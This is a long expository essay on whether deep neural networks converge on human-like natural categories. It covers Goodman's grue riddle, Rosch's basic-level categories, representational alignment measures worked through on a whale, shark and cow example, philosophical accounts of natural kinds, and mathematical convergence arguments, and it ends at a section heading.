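# Do deep networks converge on human-like natural categories?

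## The question and the measures it needs

Deep neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples. They pass their input through many layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in those layers until the output is right often enough, such as "dog" for a photograph of a dog or the next word for a stretch of text. A trained network treats some inputs as alike and others as different. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and neuroscience have compared those groupings with the categories people use, such as dog, chair or green, and have found a partial match. Interpreting this match is harder because the categories may be in the data for any good learner to find, or the networks may have picked them up from the people who took the photographs, wrote the labels and decided which networks worked.

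The philosophical form of the problem is older than the technology. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman put it in terms of emeralds and an invented colour word, "grue". Fix some future time t. By the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone examines before t and finds green is therefore also grue. A gemologist with a notebook full of entries reading "green" could replace each of them with "grue", and every entry would still be true. The entries support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree, yet the two generalisations conflict about the first emerald that someone examines after t. On one it will be green, on the other blue. (No stone has to change colour. A grue emerald that first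 comes to light after t was blue all along.)

The definition of "grue" mentions a date and that of "green" does not, but Goodman showed that this depends on which words are taken as basic. He defined "bleen" as applying to things examined before t and blue, or not so examined and green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as the basic words would need a date to define "green", as applying to things examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so logical form does not distinguish the good predicate from the bad one. Goodman called a predicate projectible when its observed instances support a generalisation to unobserved cases. The riddle is why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not. Goodman's answer appealed to the words people had used in past predictions, and W. V. Quine's appealed to natural selection.

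Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, applied the riddle to deep networks. A network that has fitted its training data is in the gemologist's position. Suppose it sorts photographs of whales from photographs of sharks and gets every training photograph right. Its answers fit the ordinary rule, but they also fit a rule that gives the right answer for every training photograph and the wrong answer for every other photograph. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the general point that deductive logic forces no relationship between the data a learner has seen and the data it has not. Any learner that generalises must therefore have an inductive bias, a preference for some patterns over others that the data did not supply. People usually defend a particular bias by pointing to its past successes, but that defence is itself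 an induction.

Practical networks do well on new photographs, so they do not follow the perverse rule. But two networks can give the same answers on the training data and still group things differently inside. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two dog detectors, one with a million adjustable numbers and one with a billion, which might well detect dogs in quite different ways. We have to look at a network's intermediate results to find out which things it groups together.

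### Representations and how networks acquire them

For each input, a layer of a network computes a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long. This list is the network's representation of the input, and we can treat it as a point in a space with one axis for each number. The individual numbers mean little, because rotating the whole cloud of points or shuffling the axes changes them but leaves every distance the same. So researchers mostly compare similarity structures, meaning the pattern of which inputs a representation places close together and which far apart. Huh and colleagues define the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of their representations (the two lists multiplied number by number, with the results added up). Alignment is the degree to which two similarity structures agree, whether they come from two networks or from a network and a person.

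How a network acquired its structure affects what an alignment score can prove. In supervised training, the network learns to reproduce labels that people have attached to each example. The standard case is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people sorted into named categories. If a network trained this way groups all the terriers together, it may only have copied that sorting. Self-supervised training creates a task from the data itself, without human labels. One common method alters a photograph in two random ways and trains the network to place the two versions near each other and away from versions of other photographs. Human choices still shape the training data, because people decided which photographs to take. Language supervision, in which a network learns to match images with captions, is an intermediate case because it uses no fixed list of categories, but the captions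 contain many human ones.

### Three kinds of agreement

Discussions of convergence often conflate three claims: that networks agree with one another, that they agree with people, and that they agree with structure in the world. The first claim does not imply the second, nor does the second imply the third.

Networks could agree with one another without agreeing with people. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that the ones that solved more of a set of 19 classification tasks also had more similar representations. If networks were converging on human representations, better networks should also match people better. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found hardly any such tendency. The correlation between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and its agreement with human similarity judgements was 0.099. Making networks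 larger did not consistently improve agreement, although the choice of training data and training task made a difference. Because the two studies used different networks and tests, they do not cleanly demonstrate that networks agree with one another and not with people, but they are enough to show that we cannot infer agreement with people from agreement among networks.

Agreement with people does not establish agreement with the world. A network trained on eighteenth-century captions that classed whales as fish would agree with the people who wrote them. Huh and colleagues concede that designers often aim, openly or not, for systems that reason and perform as humans do, and that this alone could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

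Agreement among networks also does not show that they match the world. Huh and colleagues separate the two ideas. They call the possibility that all networks that perform well represent things in the same way the "Anna Karenina scenario" (after Tolstoy's line about happy families). Their own hypothesis adds that this shared way reflects a statistical model of reality. The addition needs its own argument, because similar instruments can produce the same artefact. Buckner compares such artefacts to lens flare, the streaks and discs that a bright light leaves in a photograph. Many cameras produce lens flare, and it helps predict where the sun was, but the discs are not objects in the sky. He also raises the opposite possibility, that networks detect real features which people cannot perceive, in which case a network would agree with the world but not with us.

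The word "natural" is ambiguous. It can mean that human perception, language or practice singles out a category, or that any capable learner would recover the category from the same observations, whatever the learner was designed to do.

### What psychologists mean by a natural category

Much of what psychologists know about categories that are natural for people goes back to Eleanor Rosch. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that the division of the world into kinds is not arbitrary, because attributes do not occur in every combination equally often. For example, creatures with feathers are much more likely to have wings than creatures with fur. Before Rosch's experiments, many psychologists and anthropologists thought the division was arbitrary to begin with and that each culture taught its own version to children.

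The 1976 experiments looked for the level of generality at which people mainly divide objects into categories. In the first, 200 students listed attributes for the names of 90 objects at three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. They listed very few common attributes for furniture, many for chair, and not significantly more for kitchen chair. Descriptions of the body movements people make with the objects and the overlap of the objects' outlines showed the same pattern. People could recognise an outline averaged over several chairs or cars, but not one averaged over objects from a more general category. Rosch and colleagues called this middle level the basic level. They explained it through cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. Summed over a category's attributes, cue validity is highest at the basic level,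 because items of furniture have little in common, while kitchen chairs share most of their attributes with other chairs.

Categories also have an internal structure. Rosch and Mervis (1975) described some natural categories as built around a prototype, the clearest cases or best examples, with other members further from it. Membership is less clear at the edges. In the experiment reported in *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students judged category membership for 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed with one another about bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions.

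The basic level depends on the perceiver as well as on the world. The 1976 paper's stated aim was to show that the world contains "intrinsically separate things", but Rosch was more careful two years later in *Principles of Categorization*, where she wrote that her subject was "the perceived world and not a metaphysical world without a knower". Which attributes a creature can perceive depends on its species, and a dog's world must include structure in smells that humans miss. The basic level also depends on what the perceiver knows. Rosch and colleagues had expected the basic level for plants to be oak or maple, but their students' answers put it at tree. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later found that experts, within their own field, name and recognise things at the more specific level as readily as at the basic one. So a network that failed to reproduce the basic level might lack something that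 all learners need, or it might only differ from people in what it can perceive and what it has learned.

### The measures, worked on a whale, a shark and a cow

An invented example shows how the common measures of alignment work and how they can give different results. Network A gives the pair whale–shark a similarity of 0.8, whale–cow 0.3 and shark–cow 0.2. A person rating the same pairs gives whale–cow 0.7, whale–shark 0.5 and shark–cow 0.1. Perhaps the network's numbers reflect body shape and blue water, and the person was thinking of mammals.

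**Odd-one-out accuracy** is the simplest measure. People look at three images and pick the one least like the others. Muttenthaler and colleagues compute the network's similarity for each of the three pairs and take the image outside the most similar pair as its odd one out. Accuracy is the share of triplets on which the network's choice matches the person's. For the whale, shark and cow, the network's most similar pair is whale–shark, so its odd one out is the cow. The person finds the whale and cow most similar and picks the shark, so the network scores zero on this triplet.

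Scores need a ceiling as well as a floor, because people disagree. They agree more readily on the odd one out among a cat, a dog and a candelabra than among a knife, a table and a candelabra. The human data that Muttenthaler and colleagues used comprise 1.46 million choices by 5,301 people, over images of 1,854 kinds of object. The researchers who gathered the data collected 25 answers for each of a thousand triplets, and calculated from the spread that no model could exceed about 67% accuracy, a limit called the noise ceiling. Guessing would give 33%, so the usable range is about 33% to 67%, half as wide as it would be if people always agreed.

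**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** came from neuroscience. *Representational geometry* explains that RSA is attractive because researchers don't have to work out which brain cell corresponds to which unit of a network. They list the similarity of every pair of items according to each source, then correlate the two lists. Comparisons with people usually use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* justifies this choice by noting that different sources may use different scales, which don't affect ranks. With m pairs, and d the difference between a pair's two ranks, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)). In the example, whale–shark and whale–cow swap first and second place while shark–cow stays last, so Σd² is 2 and the RSA score is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

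**The mutual nearest-neighbour score** compares only which items lie closest to each other in two representations. For each item, one finds the k nearest neighbours in each representation and takes the share that the two sets have in common, then averages over items. With k = 1, the whale's nearest neighbour is the shark for the network and the cow for the person, so they disagree. They agree on the shark and the cow, whose nearest neighbour is the whale in both representations, so the score is 2/3. But the score expected by chance is high with so few animals. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated representations of n items score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 1/2 here. With ten neighbours among a thousand images, the setting Huh and colleagues used for their vision networks, the chance score is only about 0.01.

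**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** uses the full table of similarities, sizes included. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. Write K and L for the two tables. Centring removes the row and column averages from each. One then multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a quantity proportional to HSIC(K, L), and normalises:

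CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

The CKA score is 1 for identical structures and does not change when a representation is rotated or rescaled as a whole. Because large entries contribute most, the largest directions of variation dominate the score. Two networks that both separate animals sharply from furniture can therefore score well while disagreeing about which animals belong together. If each animal has similarity 1 to itself, the example gives a score of about 0.81.

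The last column of the table shows the average result of shuffling the person's three animals at random before comparing.

| Measure | What it compares | Score | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy | The closest pair in each triplet | 0 | 1/3 |
| RSA | The ranking of all pairs | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score, k = 1 | Each item's nearest neighbour | 2/3 | 1/2 |
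| CKA | The full tables of similarities | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The same six numbers yield total disagreement on one measure and what looks like strong agreement on another, though all the calculations are correct. The network and the person both treat the shark and the cow as the least similar pair but group the whale differently, and the measures give those two facts different weights. The scores also don't measure whose grouping is better. Grouping whales with sharks helps predict fins and streamlining, while grouping them with cows helps predict milk and lungs.

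The choice of measure has mattered just as much with real networks. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and saw only a very weak trend toward agreement; the trend became clear when they counted nearest neighbours. They defend the switch by arguing that it may not matter exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. That is reasonable if categories depend mainly on which things are most alike, but less so if broad divisions matter, such as the one between living things and artefacts. Gröger and colleagues found that, after correction for chance, the convergence on whole-table measures such as CKA largely disappears. Networks still agree about which items are near each other, but not about how near they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the two measures differ in two ways. CKA is global and uses the sizes of similarities, while the neighbour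 score is local and uses only which items are next to each other. A gap between the two scores could come from either difference.

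## What philosophers have required of a natural category

Alignment scores don't show whether a grouping is natural. Philosophers were working on that question long before these scores existed, mostly using emeralds, water and animal species as examples. Five of their standards are definite enough to turn into tests on a network. Each requires the tester to make a choice, such as whose past predictions count or which properties to treat as basic, and that choice can change the result.

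### Past predictions and inherited similarity

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman answered the grue riddle with a rule for choosing between two generalisations that fit all the evidence but conflict about the next case. We should prefer the one whose predicates are better entrenched, meaning that people have more often used them to predict unobserved cases. The rule favours "green", which has a long record of such use, over "grue", which has none. Entrenchment belongs to the things a word picks out rather than to the word itself, so predictions using "vert" and "grün" also count towards "green". New predicates can inherit entrenchment from more general ones. A chemist who isolates a new element can immediately predict that all pure samples of it will melt at the same temperature, because earlier chemists made predictions of that sort about many other elements.

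A record of use could be an accident, though. People who had always spoken of grue would have an equally long record for it, and under Goodman's rule they ought to keep using it. Goodman accepted this. He thought entrenchment is what makes predicates right, so it is no coincidence that the right ones became entrenched. He also did not much like the word "natural". Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, sides with Goodman in speaking of "relevant" kinds instead, because "natural" suggests absolute priority and doesn't suit musical works or types of machinery.

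To apply the rule to a learned feature, one would find a rival feature that fits the training data equally well but gives different answers elsewhere, then compare how often each has been used in past predictions. Much of what a network learns will have no such record if only human predictions count, but if network outputs count too, a feature in a popular image classifier may have been used in billions of predictions within a year.

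Quine wanted to know why people had used those predicates in the first place. His essay "Natural Kinds" (1969) starts from the sense of similarity that people and other animals are born with. He counts it among our "animal endowments" and presumes that natural selection produced it, to the extent that it fits nature's regularities well enough for simple predictions to succeed (reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). An animal that saw poisonous and safe berries as similar would leave fewer offspring.

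But natural selection has only had the past to work on. If t is still to come, ancestors who sorted berries by grue would have eaten the same ones as ancestors who sorted by green, and left as many children. Quine knew he was using one induction to support another and was not bothered by it. He borrowed Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their boat at sea, and held that philosophers have no position outside science from which to check it. That will satisfy people who already trust biology, but probably not others. Buckner adds that the defence is only pragmatic. Our innate sense of similarity has been a good starting point for science, but another might serve as well or better, and a network could supply one.

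Quine expected science to stop relying on innate similarity. "Color is king in our innate quality space", he wrote, but it is not so important in the universe at large. Chemists come to compare substances by their molecules and biologists compare organisms by their genes, and he thought they would eventually have no use for a general notion of kind. Khalidi (2013), in *Naturalizing Kinds*, rejects that conclusion about kinds, arguing that if the categories of a mature science support prediction and explanation, they are better candidates for natural kinds than the ones they replaced. His example is "vertebrate", which began as a name for animals with a spinal column. Biologists now use it for a group with a common ancestor, and some members have no vertebrae.

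Quine's essay yields two tests of whether a feature defines a natural category. The first is whether people with no special training group images by the feature when they sort images that differ in it. The second is whether the feature has a place in the best scientific theory of the subject. Quine's view implies that the two tests will sometimes give different results.

### Clusters and their causes

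Khalidi explains that the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill objected to Linnaeus's method of sorting plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers because plants with the same number have little else in common. Mill thought that members of a natural group share many properties that don't follow logically from one another.

Boyd (1991), in *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, defends a related modern view, that a kind is a homeostatic property cluster. Its properties tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, as common descent and interbreeding do for a species. No single property is required of every member, so a three-legged dog is still a dog. Boyd extends the account to social kinds that matter in explanation or induction.

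Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that such mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient. He thinks we cared about the mechanism because it was supposed to make the cluster stable, so we may as well require stability directly. De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* keeps the mechanism, at least in medicine, because what has gone wrong in the patient's body explains why the symptoms, the response to treatment and the prognosis go together. A doctor who knows only that they go together knows less than one who also knows why. Martínez's *Synergic Kinds* objects to defining kinds by properties that nearly always occur together, as both versions do. Observing one such property makes the others uninformative, and scientists often pick out groups of properties that are not redundant in this way.

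Whether a natural category requires a mechanism or only stability determines how to test for one in a network. One can check stability by collecting the inputs that activate a feature and measuring what else they have in common, in both old and new data. Checking for a mechanism requires changing the suspected cause and seeing whether the properties still occur together. A classifier trained on labelled photographs has made no such intervention. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points out that such networks use the effects of whatever they are predicting, and chance associations with it, as readily as its causes.

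### Short definitions and convex regions

David Lewis, in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), counted any set of things as a property, including the set of grue things. Almost all of these properties are useless for describing the world, so he singled out a few as perfectly natural. His examples were mass and charge, because physicists treat them as fundamental. Other properties are less natural the more complicated the chain of definitions needed to reach them from the perfectly natural ones. Colours rank below charge, and grue ranks below the colours. Goodman had shown that "green" and "grue" can each be defined in terms of the other, but Lewis's ranking requires definitions to start from the perfectly natural properties.

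This account has difficulty with categories like "dog". Nobody could write out a definition of a dog in terms of mass and charge, because it would be astronomically long. Plenty of pointless properties of a few particles have much shorter definitions. In reply, Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2004 that the elite properties come from every level of science, including biology. "Dog" then counts as much more natural, but someone has to decide which sciences may contribute properties.

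A test along these lines would measure the length of the shortest program that computes a feature from the chosen basic properties. Lewis would not have accepted pixel values as basic properties, even though they are the network's input, because a pixel value depends on the camera as well as on the thing in front of it.

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), Peter Gärdenfors argues that people represent things in a space with dimensions such as hue and brightness, and that a natural property is a convex region of that space. A region is convex if, for any two points in it, every point on the straight line between them is also in it. If orange is convex, for example, the shades between a reddish orange and a yellowish orange are also orange. Convexity makes a category easier to learn from a few examples. It also fits Rosch's finding that categories have best examples, or prototypes, because the categories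 are convex if each thing belongs to the one with the nearest prototype and distance is measured in a straight line.

But whether a region is convex depends on the axes. Stretching and bending the space can make a convex region concave, and one can choose axes on which grue, like green, is convex. Gärdenfors answered, much as Quine had, that the space that matters is the one people have, which evolution has shaped and psychologists can reconstruct from judgements of similarity.

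Whether the convexity test is informative for a network depends on the space used. If a unit switches on when a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer below passes a threshold, the inputs that switch it on are all the points on one side of a flat boundary in that layer's space. Those points always form a convex region. Every such unit passes the test, however strange its behaviour, so the test has to use some other space.

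### One texture under the five tests

Suppose a network has learned to respond to a fine pattern of light and dark pixels, too faint for people to notice, that occurs in 80% of dog photographs and 10% of other photographs. If half the photographs show dogs, then 89% of the photographs with the pattern show dogs, and we can suppose the same is true of new photographs. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. That part must become active on instances of the concept, and removing it must take away the concept's role in the network's predictions. In this example, the part of the network that responds to the pattern meets both conditions.

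| Standard | What the tester has to choose | Verdict on the texture |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Whose predictions count | Fails on the human record; could pass on the record of networks |
| Evolved similarity | Untrained people or mature science | Fails for people; undecided for science |
| Property cluster | Whether to require a mechanism | Depends on what produces the texture |
| Short definition | The basic properties | Very natural from pixels; very unnatural from physics |
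| Convex region | The space | Passes in the space the unit reads from; marks off no region in the space of human vision |

How natural a category counts as depends on the terms used to define it. In terms of pixels, a texture can be defined by a three-by-three-pixel filter with nine weights and a threshold. No definition that short picks out dogs, so the texture counts as far more natural than the animal. In terms of mass and charge, the definition of the texture has to include a lens, a sensor and the camera's software. Whether a category is convex depends just as much on the space used to represent it. Suppose the texture may occur anywhere in the picture. If two photographs have it in opposite corners, their average has it at half strength in each corner. That may be too weak to count, so the region need not be convex in the space of raw pixels.

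Only the property-cluster test depends on facts about dogs and cameras. If the spacing of hairs in a dog's coat produces the texture, then the texture belongs to the same cluster as the muzzle and the bark, because dog biology produces all three. But if the texture appears because owners tend to photograph their dogs at home, on phones whose software sharpens every picture, then the mechanism behind it holds together the category of phone photographs, not the category of dogs. Photographing one dog with several cameras, and a shaved dog with one of them, would help distinguish these explanations. Someone who required only stability might not need to distinguish them, since even a texture produced by phones would keep predicting "dog" for as long as owners kept using those phones.

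### Convexity in trained vision networks

Lenka Tětková and colleagues devised a score for measuring convexity in real networks. They found convex regions in many kinds of network and data, with better generalisation where convexity was greater, according to *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024). Because a network's representations may lie on a curved surface, the score uses chains of neighbours instead of straight lines. To compute it, one links each image to its ten nearest neighbours, finds the shortest chain between two images of the same category, and calculates the share of images along the chain that belong to that category. The score is the average share over all such pairs.

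Dorszewski and colleagues applied the score to three families of vision network, using 100 photographs from each of 27 broad, human-defined categories. They compared it with the networks' odd-one-out accuracy. The two scores rose together in the first half of the layers. In the late layers of networks further trained on ImageNet labels, one score tended to fall as the other rose.

On average, the further training raised convexity in the last layer by about 27 percentage points but odd-one-out accuracy by only about half a point. In the larger version of a network called BEiT, convexity rose from 20% to 72% while accuracy fell from 37% to 36%. In the smaller version of data2vec, convexity rose from 40% to 66% while accuracy fell from 41% to 34%, barely above chance. In the networks without the further training, fitting an adjustment to the human choices raised accuracy by nearly 14 points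 but convexity by only 3.

These results make sense if convexity depends on whether each category has its own region, and odd-one-out accuracy depends mostly on which regions are near each other. A network can keep tools and fruit in separate, compact regions and still put fruit nearer to tools than to vegetables. So convex human categories are weak evidence that a network shares the human sense of similarity. They are also weak evidence that the categories are natural for the data, because people defined the 27 categories and supplied the labels used in the further training. A better test would start with groups that an algorithm forms without labels.

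### Clustering algorithms

Clustering algorithms form groups of that kind. In the best-known one, k-means, the user picks a number k. The algorithm places k centres among the data points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The philosopher David Watson argued in 2023 that people learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms "or something very much like them". He thought the right number of groups depends on the question, so a coarse division and a fine one can both be correct.

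*Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* (Mollema, 2024) describes the dispute that followed. Tom Sterkenburg replied to Watson that the user has to supply a measure of distance before clustering, and that this choice largely determines the groups. A whale could be grouped with sharks or with cows, depending on the measure. Sterkenburg also thought that clustering has no clear criterion of success, and cited a proof that an ideal clustering algorithm is impossible. In the best-known result of this sort, Jon Kleinberg showed in 2002 that no clustering method can meet three seemingly reasonable conditions together: changing the units of distance doesn't change the groups, every possible grouping can be produced by some set of distances, and moving members of a group closer together and the groups further apart doesn't change the groups.

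Watson answered that he had meant only that some clustering algorithms find some natural kinds, since many algorithms produce baroque categories. He counted the choice of distance measure as part of the algorithm. His criteria of success were stability and generalisation, which researchers can test by clustering repeated random samples of the data and checking that the same groups reappear. He restated his claim to say that clustering, or something like it, is an essential part of any effort to identify natural kinds. In *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short comment from the German supercomputing centre HLRS, a practitioner responds to Watson's "some" by hoping to be using the algorithms that do identify them.

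Mollema thinks both men went too far. Clustering can help scientists approximate natural kinds without a mathematical guarantee, and whether it succeeds is an empirical question. But Watson conflated scientific classification with ordinary thought. People use the word "water" for a variety of liquids that contain much besides H₂O, and they did not arrive at the word by clustering samples of H₂O.

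Sterkenburg's point about distance seems the most important one for deep networks. Watson can count the distance as part of the algorithm, but that doesn't explain where the distance came from. A deep network learns it in training, so if researchers cluster the network's representations and find groups of dogs, chairs and trees, those groups may result from human labels or captions in the training data.

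### Classifiers, and concepts that people lack

A classifier trained on labels is weaker evidence still, because it starts from the categories in question. Ward (2026), in *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning*, makes this argument about research on male and female brains. Neuroscientists disagree about whether there are two types of brain, and Ward traces the dispute mainly to different assumptions about what a type requires. She uses cluster theories of kinds to argue that male and female brains are not natural kinds, and that supervised classification is not the same as scientific classification. She allows that some unsupervised methods might help to identify kinds if researchers use them cautiously. *Because the machine can discriminate*, a study of the field, reports that machine learning gave researchers who already believed in two distinct categories a method that suited their belief,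 and that a flurry of publications followed.

A classifier can do well even where there is no cluster, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose two equally large groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of 100 measurements, which are normally distributed and independent within each group. A single measurement identifies a person's group 54% of the time, and the best combination of all 100 does so 84% of the time. But in the whole population, any two measurements have a correlation of only about 0.01, so one is almost useless for predicting another. The combined scores form a single broad hump, and a researcher without the labels would have little reason to suspect that there were two groups.

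Freiesleben asks which concepts a network needs to classify successfully. To tell sweaters from shoes, it could use overall shape, or cues that people also use, such as pleats and laces. It could also use a texture that people ignore, or the typical background in one collection of photographs. Engineers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks with good results, so the features can't all be specific to one dataset. Freiesleben concludes that networks learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, and speculates that people probably lack many more of the concepts useful for pure prediction than they have.

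The available tools are much better at finding human concepts than concepts that people lack. In one method, researchers collect images that show a concept and images that don't, find the direction in the network's space that separates them, and check whether moving an image along that direction changes the network's answer. This has shown that colours such as red affect whether a network recognises a fire engine. But the method can't be used to look for a concept that nobody has, because nobody could collect the example images. Another method matches the areas of a photograph that activate a unit to regions that people have outlined. Its designers counted a match when the overlap was more than 4% of the combined area, and Freiesleben found that even the best examples they showed reached only about 30%. He also reports that removing matched units usually did little harm to the network's performance.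 So when researchers find many human concepts in a network, this is partly because those are the concepts they were able to look for.

### Which standards depend on people

Entrenchment and innate similarity both define "natural" relative to people, provided that entrenchment is measured by the record of human use. Convexity does too if it is measured in the human conceptual space, as Gärdenfors intended.

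Lewis's standard doesn't depend on anyone's observations or, at least in its original form, on anyone's interests. A network that has received only photographs may be unable to recover mass or charge, so a property can be perfectly natural in Lewis's sense without being natural for the data.

Property clusters are harder to classify. The mechanisms exist whether or not anyone is interested in them, but there are many stable clusters, and people name the ones that help with their own predictions. For example, geologists sort fossils by period, while zoologists sort them by family. Khalidi, who takes this example from Mill, accepts that importance varies between sciences. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, thinks that philosophers who define kinds by their usefulness for human inductions have given up more than they admit, because such a definition is compatible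 with conventionalism, the view that people draw the boundaries between kinds, but not with traditional realism about kinds.

Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, takes an intermediate position, on which natural kinds are the categories that best serve us and would also best serve a wide range of agents with other aims and abilities. That makes them fairly objective, though not completely. Of all these proposals, this one comes closest to what "natural for the data" means, and it gives neural networks an obvious use, as agents whose categories we can inspect. How much they can add depends on how far their aims and training differ from ours, so the categories of a network trained on human captions are not very independent evidence.

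## Mathematical arguments that learners should reach the same categories

On Franklin-Hall's account, a natural kind is a category that agents with many different aims would all do well to use. Mathematics can help with part of that idea, because if we know what a learner minimises in training, we can sometimes work out which representation it will learn and whether a different learner would learn the same one. Several proofs of this sort now exist, and all of them assume that the learners already have something in common. How much a proof shows about natural categories depends on what the learners are assumed to share.

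### Many tasks, large networks and simple solutions

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to converge. One is that networks now have to solve many tasks. The representations that support both telling dogs from cats and judging how far away they are can't outnumber those that support either task. Each new task or training example leaves fewer candidates. This produces convergence only if the tasks are broad and the networks share them. Huh and colleagues accept that a system that predicts protein structure and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common. The remaining candidates must also resemble one another, which doesn't follow from there being fewer of them.

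Another reason to expect convergence is that larger networks have more capacity. If a training objective has a single best representation, two small networks may both be unable to compute it and learn different substitutes, while two large ones both get close to it. This argument assumes that a single best representation exists and that a network which performs almost as well as possible has almost that representation.

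Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that that last assumption can fail for a family of networks that includes many language models and ordinary classifiers. These networks turn each input into a point and each possible answer into an arrow. The larger the inner product of the point and the arrow, the more probable the answer. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their points and arrows spread over all the dimensions of the space, then a linear map turns one representation into the other. But if the probabilities are only nearly the same, the representations can be very different.

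Two classifiers can make almost identical predictions while arranging their categories differently. One might place its photographs in five clusters around a circle, in the order dog, cat, lorry, ship, frog, while a second has them in the order dog, lorry, frog, cat, ship. In both, the arrow for each answer points at the matching cluster. Lengthening the arrows makes both classifiers more certain of the right answers, so the difference between their predictions shrinks towards zero. The clusters don't move, so dogs remain between cats and frogs in the first classifier and between lorries and ships in the second.

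Nielsen and colleagues also found that some networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, had quite dissimilar representations despite performing similarly well. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, as the capacity argument predicts. Even for networks with exactly equal predictions, the guarantee is only that their representations are related by a linear map, which can stretch one axis and squash another. This changes the distances between items and can change which items are nearest neighbours.

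The remaining reason is that deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency is stronger in larger networks. The argument assumes that different networks favour the same kind of simplicity and that one similarity structure is the simplest.

In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) study whether linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights, learn the same similarity structure. If we double one of the numbers in a layer and halve the weights that the next layer applies to it, the output doesn't change, but items that differ on that number are now further apart. Almost all of the equally good solutions therefore have different similarity structures. Ordinary training still leads to solutions that agree, because it adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples,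 and the randomness acts as a slight penalty on solutions where the error is very sensitive to the weights. Ziyin and Chuang prove that all the solutions with the smallest penalty have the same similarity structure, apart from overall scale. This holds for any two layers of any two such networks, even if the networks differ in width and depth.

A preference for a kind of simplicity can produce perfect agreement, at least in this model. But the preference comes from the training method and may have nothing to do with how simple the world is. The proof also requires that the two networks' inputs be reversible transformations of each other and that both networks learn the same targets. The agreement breaks down if the errors that remain after training depend on the input, as they usually would in practice.

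Given these arguments, it is unsurprising that different real networks represent the same items as close neighbours, a finding that *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes as robust. The arguments do not establish what the networks are converging on.

### What a contrastive learner's similarities measure

Huh and colleagues propose an answer for contrastive learning, a type of self-supervised training in which a model learns to classify pairs of observations as positive or negative. In their version, a positive pair is two observations made close together in time, and a negative pair is two observations picked independently at random.

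Let P(a, b) be the probability that a positive pair consists of a and b, in that order, let P(a) be the overall frequency of a, and let p be the share of training pairs that are positive. The pair (a, b) appears as a positive pair with probability p · P(a, b), and as a negative pair with probability (1 − p) · P(a) · P(b). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the pair is positive.

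The learner gives each pair a score, which a standard formula converts into a probability that the pair is positive. Training penalises the learner for giving a low probability to the right answer. The average penalty is smallest when the score equals the logarithm of the true odds:

score(a, b) = ln [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + ln [ p / (1 − p) ]

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often. The second term is the same for every pair, so it only shifts all the scores equally.

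The learner computes its score as the inner product of the two representations, which is how Huh and colleagues define similarity. So if training succeeds, the similarity of two observations is their PMI plus a constant. The same holds for another common form of contrastive training, in which the learner has to pick the true partner from a set that also contains several random observations.

The argument also extends to two learners with different kinds of data. Suppose that every event produces one image and one caption, and that no two events share an image or a caption. Then two images occur close together exactly when their captions do, because both occur close together exactly when the two events do. The probabilities, and therefore the PMI, are the same for images and captions. A learner that has only images and a learner that has only captions will therefore arrive at the same similarities,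 apart from the constant. Huh and colleagues conclude that both represent the statistics of the underlying events, an idea they also tried out on colours.

### A world with four observations

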